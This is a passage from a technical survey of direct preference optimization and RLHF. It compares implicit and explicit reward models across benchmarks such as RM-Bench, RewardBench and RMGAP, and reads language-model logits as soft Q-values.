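|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.000003 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.000009 |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | 0.059 |
| 0.05 | 3.5 billion | 3,487 |

In every row, the implicit reward of A exceeds that of B by $\ln 3$, so the policy's reward model correctly predicts that 75 percent of people prefer A. But the policy itself is more likely to produce A than B only in the last row.

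This is consistent because the implicit reward measures how much training changed the odds. If A has a higher implicit reward than B, the odds of A over B are higher than they were in the reference model, but A may still be less likely than B. Wills and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. A may even have become less likely than it was before training. If A falls from 2 percent to 1 percent while B falls from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, the odds of A over B still rise tenfold, and the probability they lose goes to other responses, which may be better or worse.

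The factor also applies where the reference model was already doing well. Suppose it gives A three times the probability of B, exactly in proportion to people's preferences. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimum raises the odds of A over B from 3 to 177,147, leaving B with almost no probability. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) define the ideal policy as one that reflects preferences in proportion. They prove, under mild assumptions, that if minimizing the DPO loss improves a policy where its reference model was poor, it must also make the policy worse where the reference model was already ideal. This is a reasonable criticism of the objective, but it doesn't contradict the equivalence, because RLHF with the same penalty weight and an accurate reward model has the same optimum.

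### One label per pair

Everything so far assumed that the true preference rates are known, but preference datasets rarely contain them. Rafailov and colleagues used one dataset of 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a label for the preferred one. Because each pair has only one label, its observed preference rate is always 0 or 100 percent, even if people in general would split 75 to 25.

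The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward grows, so it has no minimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show what follows for the optimal policy. If the observed preference is unanimous, the rejected response gets probability zero, whatever the penalty weight, and $\beta$ no longer keeps the policy near its reference model. They add that a few labels per pair may not help much, since a true rate of 80 percent can easily look like 100. (With three labels, this happens 51 percent of the time.)

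An explicit reward model fitted to the same labels should also have infinite reward gaps. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is nonetheless more robust in practice, because developers regularize the reward model, which leaves it underfitted. The policy is then trained on finite scores, so the KL penalty still has an effect. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

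They tested the prediction on a toy problem with three possible responses and one comparison of each pair, in which one response won both of its comparisons. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put almost all the probability on the winner at every penalty weight they tried. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), trains toward a fixed, finite gap instead. With two responses, a uniform reference model and a unanimous preference, the IPO optimum gives the winner 62 percent of the probability at a penalty weight of 1 and 99 percent at 0.1, while the DPO optimum gives it 100 percent at both.

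The toy policy has a separate adjustable number for each response, so it can fit every label perfectly. A language model shares its weights across all prompts, so it can learn the true rates from similar pairs, unless it trains long enough to memorize the labels. Developers therefore stop DPO early. The implicit reward then depends partly on when they stopped, which the theorem about the optimum does not account for. The policy may also be far from the reference model by then. To predict a label with 99 percent confidence at $\beta=0.1$, it must multiply the reference odds by $99^{10}$, or about $10^{20}$.

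### A policy class that is too small

A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts and responses, so it can't represent every policy, and the true reward may not be the implicit reward of any policy it can represent. Statisticians call this misspecification. Gopalan and colleagues prove that in that case DPO finds the implicit reward, among those the model can represent, that minimizes the KL divergence between true and predicted preferences, weighted by how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

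The example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is best. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It can make the first response more likely than the third only by making the second less likely than the third by the same factor.

Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. People prefer the first 73 percent of the time, and DPO sets $\theta$ to match that rate. With a penalty weight of 1, the probability of the first response rises to 67 percent, and the probability of the second, which is the best response, falls from 33 percent to 9 percent. The average true reward drops from 2 before training to 1.85, and the policy's implicit reward ranks the best response last. If nearly all the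 comparisons had been between the first response and the second, $\theta$ would have moved in the other direction and the best response would have become more likely.

Neither more data nor better optimization would help, because the example already assumes unlimited labels from a true Bradley–Terry model and exact minimization of the loss. The result depends on which pairs are compared. RLHF avoids the problem in this example because its reward model can learn all three rewards separately, however unbalanced the comparisons are, and the second stage then finds the best value of $\theta$ for those rewards.

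Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out when RLHF or DPO has the advantage. They assume exact optimization with unlimited data and judge policies by true reward minus the KL penalty. If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the optimum, the two methods do equally well. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes strictly better. Collecting new comparisons from the policy during training doesn't always close this gap. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because it doesn't have to learn the preferences through a reward model that can't represent them. This case is realistic, since an early OpenAI system paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. If both are limited in exactly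 matching ways, the methods again do equally well. If their limits differ, either method can do better.

With limited data, Shi and colleagues find a gap even when both models can represent what they need to. In their construction, the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. After $n$ comparisons, a reward model that looks for few features has an error of about $k\ln d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, these are roughly $92/n$ and $10{,}000/n$, ignoring constants. The policy's log-ratios mix the features together, so DPO can't take advantage of the reward depending on so few of them.

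How much misspecification matters for real language models is harder to establish. Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified algorithm, AuxDPO, which gives each response in the training data an extra adjustable reward that the policy doesn't have to represent. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a general preference dataset and tested it on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. The model answered 25 percent correctly before preference training, 27 percent after DPO and 39 percent after AuxDPO. The improvement is large and in the direction their theory predicts, but it doesn't directly measure misspecification, because the thousands of extra rewards could help in other ways, such as by absorbing noise in the labels.

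### A poor reference model

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence has a hidden condition. Write $\Delta r^*$ for the true reward gap between the preferred and the dispreferred response. The optimal odds favour the preferred response only if

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{\Delta r^*}{\beta}.$$

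Their theorem is that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if this holds for every pair in the data.

The example with the one-in-a-million odds violates the condition, because the left side is $\ln 10^{-6}\approx-13.8$ and the right side is $-10\ln 3\approx-11.0$. DPO and RLHF still have the same optimum for this pair, although the theorem implies that their optima should differ. When 75 percent of the labels favour A, the population DPO loss is lowest where the implicit reward gap is $\ln 3$. The policy's log-odds are then $-13.8+11.0=-2.8$, or odds of 0.059, which is exactly the RLHF optimum. The more general theorem of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues implies that this equivalence must hold.

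Yang and colleagues reach a different answer because they treat the preferred response as the winner every time. In an appendix, they clarify that the algebra behind DPO holds whether or not the condition does. The split arises, they write, because the DPO loss on a pair always falls as the policy's odds rise, so its optimum is at infinity, whereas the RLHF optimum is finite and may favour the wrong response. This is the problem of one label per pair again, and it doesn't depend on their condition. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the condition holds comfortably, and the RLHF optimum for the true reward has odds of 59,049. With unanimous labels, DPO's optimum is still at infinity. (The comparison is also a little unfair to DPO, which has to learn from the labels while RLHF gets the true reward. A reward model fitted to the same unanimous labels would have no finite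 optimum either.)

The two methods agree when the data contain the true preference rates and disagree when every pair has a fixed winner, whether or not the inequality holds. When the inequality is violated, an optimal policy does not always prefer the responses that people prefer. Anyone who thought equivalence to RLHF guaranteed that it would was also mistaken about RLHF. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF can also end up preferring the wrong response, but they regard this as the correct trade-off between reward and penalty.

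Their condition can still be used to test that belief, and their measurements suggest that the condition often fails. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta$ at 0.1, 45.5 percent of preference pairs violated it. The reference model's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.69, while $\Delta r^*/\beta$ averaged only 0.20. With a spread that large, the one-in-a-million odds in the example are not unusual.

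But the average of 0.20 looks too small. At $\beta=0.1$ it corresponds to a reward gap of 0.02, which in the Bradley–Terry model is a preference of 50.5 percent to 49.5. The reward scores were probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. If the typical preference were 75 percent, the correction would be 11.0 instead of 0.20. Assuming the reference model's log-odds are roughly normally distributed, about 37 percent of pairs would then violate the condition, which is lower but still a large share.

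The condition compares the probabilities of two exact strings, and every additional token makes a string less likely. If each token lowers the log probability by half a nat on average, 100 extra tokens lower it by 50 nats. A model may usually give the long, careful answers that people prefer and still assign any particular long answer a lower probability than one particular short one. We therefore cannot conclude from the condition that the optimal policy gives worse answers to nearly half of all prompts.

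Yang and colleagues also deliberately made the reference model worse by first training it on rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 percent of the data, which raised the share of violations to 53, 57 and 60 percent. They then trained on the remaining data with DPO and with their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO), which adds a margin to the loss so that the policy has to favour the preferred response outright. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, DPO won 15 to 17 percent of comparisons after adjustment for length, and CPO won 24 to 28 percent. This is good evidence that DPO performs badly when the reference model is poor. But the experiment compares DPO with CPO, so it can't show that DPO and RLHF behave differently, and the formula for the optimal odds predicts that a poor reference model would affect RLHF in the same way.

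DPO does have a practical weakness, which Yang and colleagues identify in its gradient. The weight on a pair shrinks as the policy improves on the reference model, whether or not the policy yet gives the preferred response the higher probability. At $\beta=0.1$, a pair whose reference log-odds are one standard deviation below zero starts with a weight of 0.5, but the weight is below 0.01 by the time the policy gives the two responses equal probability. In a training run of ordinary length, many such pairs may never reach equal probability, even though the labels always favour the same response and the loss would keep falling indefinitely. The implicit reward, however, ranks a pair correctly as soon as the odds move at all in the right direction.

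## How well the implicit reward works in trained models

Researchers have tested DPO models with two measures that are easy to confuse. Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. Reward accuracy is the share in which the implicit reward is higher for the preferred response. In the example with the one-in-a-million odds, the implicit reward was correct but the ranking was wrong. The ranking can also be correct when the implicit reward is wrong. If the reference model favours the preferred response by 3 to 1 and training changes the odds to 2 to 1, the policy still ranks the pair correctly, but the implicit reward is higher for the other response. The claim that a language model is secretly a reward model is about reward accuracy.

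In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) scored the same responses both ways. Their benchmark pairs a better response with a subtly worse one, so guessing would get 50 percent. It also varies length and formatting so that a model can't succeed just by preferring long, tidy answers. They tested DPO models with 13 billion parameters, each trained on a different preference dataset, and explicit reward models trained on the same datasets. Scoring responses with a DPO model but without its reference model means ranking them by the policy's own probabilities.

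| Preference data | Policy's probability alone | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4 | 62.1 | 60.1 |
| StackExchange | 53.6 | 59.9 | 56.9 |
| Nectar | 44.6 | 58.8 | 54.1 |
| Chatbot Arena | 47.8 | 57.5 | 52.2 |

The implicit reward was 6 to 14 points more accurate than the policy's own probability, so poor ranking accuracy is weak evidence about the implicit reward. It was also 2 to 5 points more accurate than the explicit reward models, which most other comparisons have not found.

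### Observed and ideal rankings

The formula for the optimal odds lets us calculate how a perfectly trained policy would rank each pair, without training anything. The calculation uses the reference model's probabilities, the penalty weight $\beta$, and the share of people who preferred each response. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, did this calculation for four models released in 2023 and early 2024, using pairs from the AlpacaFarm dataset. They repeated it for a range of penalty weights, so each model has a range of ideal accuracies.

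When each log-probability was divided by the length of the response, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 54 percent of the pairs correctly, compared with a median ideal of 98 percent. Without the correction for length, the figures were 42 and 99 percent. An accuracy below 50 percent is possible because people tend to prefer longer responses, which are usually less probable. The other three models, two of which were not trained with DPO, did about equally badly. Across all four, the gap between the observed accuracy and the median ideal ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

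The size of this gap is less certain than it looks. The length-corrected ideal is calculated by putting length-corrected probabilities into a formula that holds for ordinary ones, so it isn't quite the optimum of the DPO loss. The uncorrected comparison avoids this problem, but it depends heavily on how much people really agree. Where all the raters agreed, Chen and colleagues used an agreement rate just below 100 percent, but a handful of raters can easily agree by chance.

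By a rough calculation, much of the measured gap could come from treating near-unanimous labels as the truth. Suppose a reference model ranks 40 percent of pairs correctly and its log-odds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 47 nats, about what Yang and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a preference share of 99 percent on every pair moves the optimal log-odds by 46 nats, and perfect training would raise ranking accuracy to about 77 percent. If the true share were 80 percent, the optimal log-odds would move by only 14 nats, and perfect training would raise accuracy to about 52 percent.

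Chen and colleagues also don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and one of their experiments shows why. They followed a model with 2.8 billion parameters through DPO training and had GPT-4 judge its answers. At first its ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, as its weights moved further from the reference model's, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving.

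### Why DPO rarely corrects a wrong ranking

Every pair starts training with the same loss, however badly the reference model ranks it. Suppose the reference model favours the wrong response by $c$ nats. The loss on the pair is $-\ln\sigma\big(\beta(\ell+c)\big)$, where $\ell$ is the policy's log-odds in favour of the preferred response. The policy's ranking becomes correct when $\ell$ reaches zero, so Chen and colleagues conclude that it is correct exactly when

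$$\text{loss}\le-\ln\sigma(\beta c).$$

Since this is a log loss, the condition amounts to a minimum confidence that the implicit reward must reach before the policy ranks the pair correctly. For $\beta=0.1$:

| Reference odds against the preferred response | Loss needed (nats) | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 10 to 1 | 0.585 | 56% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.406 | 67% |
| 1 million to 1 | 0.224 | 80% |
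| $10^{20}$ to 1 | 0.010 | 99% |

If 75 percent of people prefer the response, a well-trained implicit reward should predict that preference with 75 percent confidence. The rankings in the last two rows would then still be wrong, and more training toward the true preferences wouldn't correct them. Longer training on a single fixed label eventually would, but only by making the model far more confident than it should be.

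Chen and colleagues trained three models, from the small GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, they tracked the rankings of 1,000 training pairs during training. When the loss on held-out data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the implicit reward gap on pairs that were already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

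They conclude that the DPO objective is badly suited to correcting rankings, and that practical training ends far from the theoretical optimum. Both conclusions seem right, but the difficulty with rankings is partly a property of the optimum itself, as the table shows. These were training pairs, so a failure to generalize can't explain the incorrect rankings. The experiment also doesn't contradict the main equivalence, which never required the policy to rank pairs correctly.

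### Implicit and explicit reward models on new data

If an explicit reward model and a DPO model both reached the minimum of the population loss, they would rank every pair covered by the data the same way. So if their reward accuracy differs on such pairs, at least one of them is not at the optimum. On pairs the data doesn't cover, two models at the optimum could still disagree.

*RewardBench* (2024), a public benchmark by Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, gave an early sign of a difference between implicit and explicit rewards. It scored dozens of available models, using the implicit reward for those trained with DPO. The best explicit model scored 89.0, and the largest Tulu 2 DPO model scored 76.1. On test sets from older preference datasets, the three Tulu 2 models scored between 48 and 53 percent, about chance, while the leading explicit models scored between 71 and 75. But the models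 also differed in base model and training data. Some of the explicit models had trained on data from the same sources as the tests, although others that did well had not.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, removed most of these differences. They started from three language models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model from each on the same preference data. They did this separately for three datasets and repeated each run three times. They then tested every reward model on new pairs from its own dataset and on pairs from five other datasets.

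On new pairs from the same dataset, the two types were about equally good, and the explicit model was ahead in 52 percent of the experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90 percent. Under this distribution shift, the implicit reward trailed by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. It could do worse on the other datasets even when it fit the original data better. The Gemma-7B implicit reward trained on HH-RLHF scored 75.3 on that dataset, compared with 71.7 for the explicit model, but 66.3 on the other datasets, compared with 68.3.

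Datasets differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, so Lin and colleagues also varied these separately using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the prompts and had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new answers, which GPT-4 compared. The implicit reward was less accurate in both cases.

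The implicit reward sometimes did better than the explicit one. When Gemma-2B was trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, its implicit reward scored about a point higher on two of the other five datasets and averaged 60.1 against 56.3 on RewardBench. With the two other training sets, it scored 6 to 7 points lower on RewardBench. So the implicit reward's disadvantage is common but modest, and it depends on the data, though it can still matter in practice. When Lin and colleagues used each type of reward to label data for two further rounds of DPO, the explicit labels led to a win rate of 13.9 percent against GPT-4, and the implicit labels to 11.1 percent.

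### Why exact wording matters

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer an explanation based on how each type of reward changes in one step of gradient descent. For a prompt and response, a language model computes a representation $h$, whose numbers tend to reflect the meaning of the text. An explicit reward model multiplies these numbers by a list of weights $u$ and adds up the results. Their analysis keeps the representations fixed and trains only the last layer. If a training step uses a pair $(x,y_w,y_l)$, the explicit reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

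$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $g$ is a positive number that shrinks as the model learns the pair. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two representations point in similar directions. The reward of $\bar y$ goes up if its representation is more like the preferred response's than the rejected response's, whatever words $\bar y$ contains.

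The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so its change involves every pairing of a token in $\bar y$ with a token in the training responses. Up to a small error, it is

$$\Delta\hat r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta g\beta^2\,\big[S(y_w)-S(y_l)\big],\qquad S(v)=\sum_{k,j}\rho_{k,j}(v)\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\,h_{x,v_{<j}}\big\rangle.$$

The representations are now those of the text before token $k$ of $\bar y$ and before token $j$ of the training response $v$. Each inner product has a coefficient that depends on the tokens themselves:

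$$\rho_{k,j}(v)=\mathbf 1[\bar y_k=v_j]-\pi(\bar y_k\mid x,v_{<j})-\pi(v_j\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})+\sum_t\pi(t\mid\bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi(t\mid x,v_{<j}).$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The last term measures how much the two next-token distributions overlap.

Suppose that in two similar contexts the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and "sure" 0.4, and spreads the rest thinly. The overlap term is then about $0.25+0.16=0.41$. If the preferred training response and the new response both use "yes", the coefficient is $1-0.5-0.5+0.41=0.41$, and this term raises the new response's reward. If the new response uses "sure" instead, the coefficient is $0-0.4-0.5+0.41=-0.49$, and the term lowers it. Probabilities have to add up to one, a constraint that explicit reward models don't have, so "yes" gains partly at the expense of "sure", although the two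 words mean the same here.

The contrast is sharpest when every response is a single token and the model's representations are fixed. Each training step then changes the output weights of only two tokens, the preferred one and the rejected one. The ratio between the probabilities of any two tokens that never appeared in the training responses does not change, so their implicit rewards remain equal however long training lasts. Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward's accuracy on such tokens is exactly 50 percent, counting ties as half. An explicit reward model can rank the same tokens correctly if their representations are well organized. No practical system meets both conditions of the proof, but in their experiments Razin and colleagues trained all the weights on responses of ordinary length.

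In one experiment, Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small language models to prefer handwritten responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. All of the reward models ranked the original responses perfectly, even for new statements. The researchers then reworded the responses without changing their meaning, using "certainly" for "yes" and "nope" for "no", for example. The explicit reward models were still 100 percent accurate. The implicit ones were right only about 2 percent of the time, much worse than guessing, so training had made them prefer disagreement when the wording was new.

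This demonstrates the mechanism well, but 2 percent is not a typical failure rate. With only two reworded responses of each kind, there were four possible pairs, and a reward model that gets one pair wrong will probably get it wrong for almost every statement.

### Checking answers without being able to produce them

Other researchers had suggested a different reason for the weakness of implicit rewards. A DPO model has to generate good responses as well as judge them, and generating is often harder. If judging well required learning to generate well, implicit rewards would do badly on tasks where generating is much harder than judging.

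Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one even if the policy's total probability of answering correctly is no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference model's. For example, suppose the task is to find a Hamiltonian cycle in a graph with ten points, meaning a route along the graph's lines that visits every point once and returns to the start. If there is only one such cycle, 20 of the 3.6 million possible orderings of the points describe it, since the route can start anywhere and go in either direction. A reference model that guesses orderings at random is right about once in 181,000 attempts. With $\delta=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the implicit reward can score every correct ordering above every incorrect one while the policy is at most 148 times as likely to be right as the reference model, which is still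 less than once in a thousand attempts.

Researchers tested whether an implicit reward has to learn to generate before it can judge. They trained a language model of one billion parameters on 1,000 graphs to prefer orderings that form a Hamiltonian cycle. On 200 new graphs, the implicit reward picked the correct ordering in 99.3 percent of pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0 percent. But when the policy generated one ordering for each training and test graph, none formed a Hamiltonian cycle. This is strong evidence that an implicit reward can learn to judge without first learning to generate. It doesn't rule out that doing both jobs reduces its accuracy somewhat on other tasks.

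### Rewordings, translations and new subjects

For a more realistic comparison, Razin and colleagues trained reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and another on 1,000 pairs of mathematics solutions. GPT-4.1 paraphrased and translated the responses in the chat test. The researchers checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the original meaning. The table gives average reward accuracy in percent.

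| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | The same, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| Chat | The same, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Chat | The same, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Chat | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Chat | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Chat | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| Mathematics | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
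| Mathematics | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |

As the theory predicts, the explicit reward was better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, the implicit reward often did as well or better. The chat-trained implicit rewards averaged 72.0 percent on the mathematics and code tests, and the explicit ones averaged 62.1 percent.

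That advantage comes entirely from the two RewardBench tests, and sensitivity to exact tokens might explain part of it. According to *RewardBench*, the correct and incorrect versions of its code examples often differ by only one or two tokens, which should favor a reward that reacts to individual tokens. Its mathematics test compares reference solutions with wrong answers written by a model, so style may be enough to tell them apart. Oddly, the implicit reward did much better on this test after training on chat than after training on mathematics. Razin and colleagues do not determine the cause of the advantage.

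The results of Razin and colleagues also partly disagree with those of Lin and colleagues. On new pairs from the same dataset, Lin and colleagues found no consistent difference, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of 11 points for chat. On the RewardBench reasoning tests, which cover mathematics and code, Lin and colleagues' Gemma-2B explicit model trained on UltraFeedback beat the implicit one by 83.0 to 71.7. The amount of training data may explain the disagreement. Lin and colleagues went through about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs once or twice, whereas Razin and colleagues went through 2,000 pairs five times, until both types of model ranked over 99 percent of the training pairs correctly. With so few examples, the results depend more on how each type of model generalizes.

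The near-perfect fit shows that both types had almost minimized the training loss, so poor optimization can't explain the difference on new chat pairs. The models had learned their particular examples without learning the preferences behind them, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition on the population loss. Even a policy at the exact minimum of the population loss could still have misjudged the French and Spanish responses, because the training distribution contained nothing like them.

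### Results from 2025 and 2026

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adapt to what a particular user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, such as a terse legal definition and a chatty explanation for teenagers. Language models then wrote four prompts, each best answered by a different response, and two rewordings of each prompt. A DPO model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, picked the right response in 55.4 percent of pairs, compared with 70.0 percent for the best explicit reward model.

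These two models have different base models and training data, so the 15-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of using an implicit rather than an explicit reward. A fairer comparison is with Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM, an explicit reward model with the same base as the DPO model. It scored 62.7 percent, about 7 points more than the DPO model. It also chose the best of the four responses 39.3 percent of the time, compared with 31.1 percent for the DPO model and 25 percent for guessing.

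Each of the four responses is the right answer to one of the prompts, so a reward model that ignores the prompt and always ranks the responses in the same order gets exactly 50 percent of pairs right, the same as chance. The two DPO models in the test scored only slightly higher, at 55.4 and 54.5 percent. But in 56 to 59 percent of cases, they ranked all four responses in the same order for every rewording of a prompt. Random orders would all match in only about one in 600 cases. The DPO models seem to rank the responses in a fairly fixed order that depends little on the style the user wants.

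Zhou and Li compute the implicit reward by summing the log-ratios of all the tokens. This is correct for the standard DPO loss, up to the constant $\beta$, which doesn't affect rankings. Some developers use a version of the loss that divides by response length, and for their models the sum would be the wrong score. The error could matter here because the tersest responses average 528 tokens and the most verbose average 1,117. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, so it is uncertain how well the results would carry over to real users.

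Comparisons that keep the base model the same are still limited to fairly small models. The largest here are the 13-billion-parameter models in *RM-Bench*, and the DPO models in the 2026 test are from 2023 and 2024. The same gap may not exist in much larger current models, whose representations and training data are very different.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a newer general benchmark, doesn't settle the matter. It raised the difficulty by having reward models pick the one correct response out of four on most of its tests. The top score was 84.1 percent, and the 21 leading models are all explicit reward models or language models prompted to act as judges. The absence of DPO models from this list is weak evidence, because the list doesn't compare DPO models with explicit reward models that share the same base model and training data.

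Their experiments are more informative about the policy. They started from the reference model for Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO and trained it by reinforcement learning with 17 different explicit reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests of general ability, and the DPO model averaged 60.3. Reinforcement learning reached about the same level as DPO with any reasonably good reward model that came from the same model family and had been trained on similar prompts, and the best run did slightly better. Lin and colleagues argue that the implicit reward's accuracy directly implies how close the policy is to optimal. That would be true if training reached the optimum, but the DPO model that scored only 55.4 percent as a judge of style was about as good a policy as most of those trained with explicit rewards.

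## Language models read as value functions and energy functions

The implicit reward in DPO scores finished responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. A standard way to score single steps in reinforcement learning is the Q-function, which gives the total future reward to expect from an action, assuming the best possible choices afterwards. In chess, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the Q-value of a move is the chance of winning if you play perfectly after it. Several papers argue that a language model's logits are already Q-values. If so, every language model contains a reward for each token it could write.

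### The soft Bellman equation

For a language model, an action $a$ is the next token, the state $s$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the next state $s'$ is $s$ with $a$ added at the end. Each token earns a reward $r(s,a)$, which may be zero for every token but the last. Theorists usually also give the policy a bonus for randomness (its entropy), which makes the Q-function a "soft" one. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the best policy satisfies

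$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)},\qquad V(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s').$$

The last formula is the soft Bellman equation, which says that a token's Q-value is its reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The value $V(s)$ is a smoothed maximum of the Q-values, so two tokens with Q-values of 3 and 0 give a value of 3.05. No tokens follow a completed response, so its value is zero.

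The formula for $\pi$ is the same softmax that turns logits into probabilities. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat the logits as Q-values and solve the Bellman equation for the reward, which gives $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s')$ for any weights. With a KL penalty, one also subtracts $\beta\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)$.

Summing the token rewards of a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves DPO's implicit reward plus $V(x)$, the value of the prompt, which is the same for every response to it. DPO can therefore train token-level rewards even though its labels compare whole responses. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any token-level reward, but only up to changes that move reward between neighbouring tokens without affecting the optimal policy.

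### Credit assignment and search

Rafailov and colleagues then looked for credit assignment, meaning that a model trained on judgments of whole responses has learned which tokens were responsible. They used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. One poster had asked for a salary of 38k to 45k and been offered 38k. They altered a correct summary of that post so that the offer became 250k and the entry-level job became a management position. When they coloured each token by its implicit reward, the altered parts stood out and the other tokens kept similar values. Credit assignment would look like this, but the evidence is a handful of coloured examples. They call it qualitative and ask for larger studies.

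Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. If the logits are Q-values, the reward collected so far plus the value of the current state equals the log-probability of the text so far plus a constant (counting the $\beta\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ terms as reward). Searching for probable text is then the same as searching for high reward. In their experiment on 256 new posts, keeping five candidates raised the model's win rate, meaning how often GPT-4 preferred its summary to the dataset's, by 10 to 15 percent. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell.

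Rafailov and colleagues plausibly interpret the fall as over-optimization of a learned reward. The improvement with five candidates is weaker evidence for their theory, since beam search has long been used to improve generated text and the improvement can be explained without a reward. The fall also counts against a strong reading of the title. If the logits were accurate Q-values for what people want from a summary, a more thorough search should not have produced worse summaries.

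The paper also explains why the probability of preferred responses often falls during DPO training, which had puzzled many users. Averaged over responses drawn from the reference model, the implicit reward equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. Developers often make the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so those responses resemble its output and their implicit reward must fall on average. In the experiment, the implicit reward fell for both preferred and rejected responses, while the gap between them grew. When the reference model had not been fine-tuned this way, the implicit reward of preferred responses stayed above zero. The argument combines an exact identity with an assumption about the data, and it does not require the policy to be optimal.

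### Next-token models and whole-response energies

An energy-based model gives each whole response a single number and turns these numbers into probabilities. Blondel and colleagues work with the negative energy $R$, so that higher is more probable, as with a reward:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{R(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{R(x,y')}}.$$

They split $R$ into token rewards and prove that the soft Bellman equation is a bijection between token rewards and logits. Corresponding token rewards and logits give every response the same probability.

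Suppose every response has two tokens, each either A or B. Starting with A earns a reward of 1, choosing A after B earns 3, and every other choice earns 0.

| Response | Token rewards | Total $R$ | $e^R$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1, 0 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.102 |
| AB | 1, 0 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.102 |
| BA | 0, 3 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.757 |
| BB | 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.038 |

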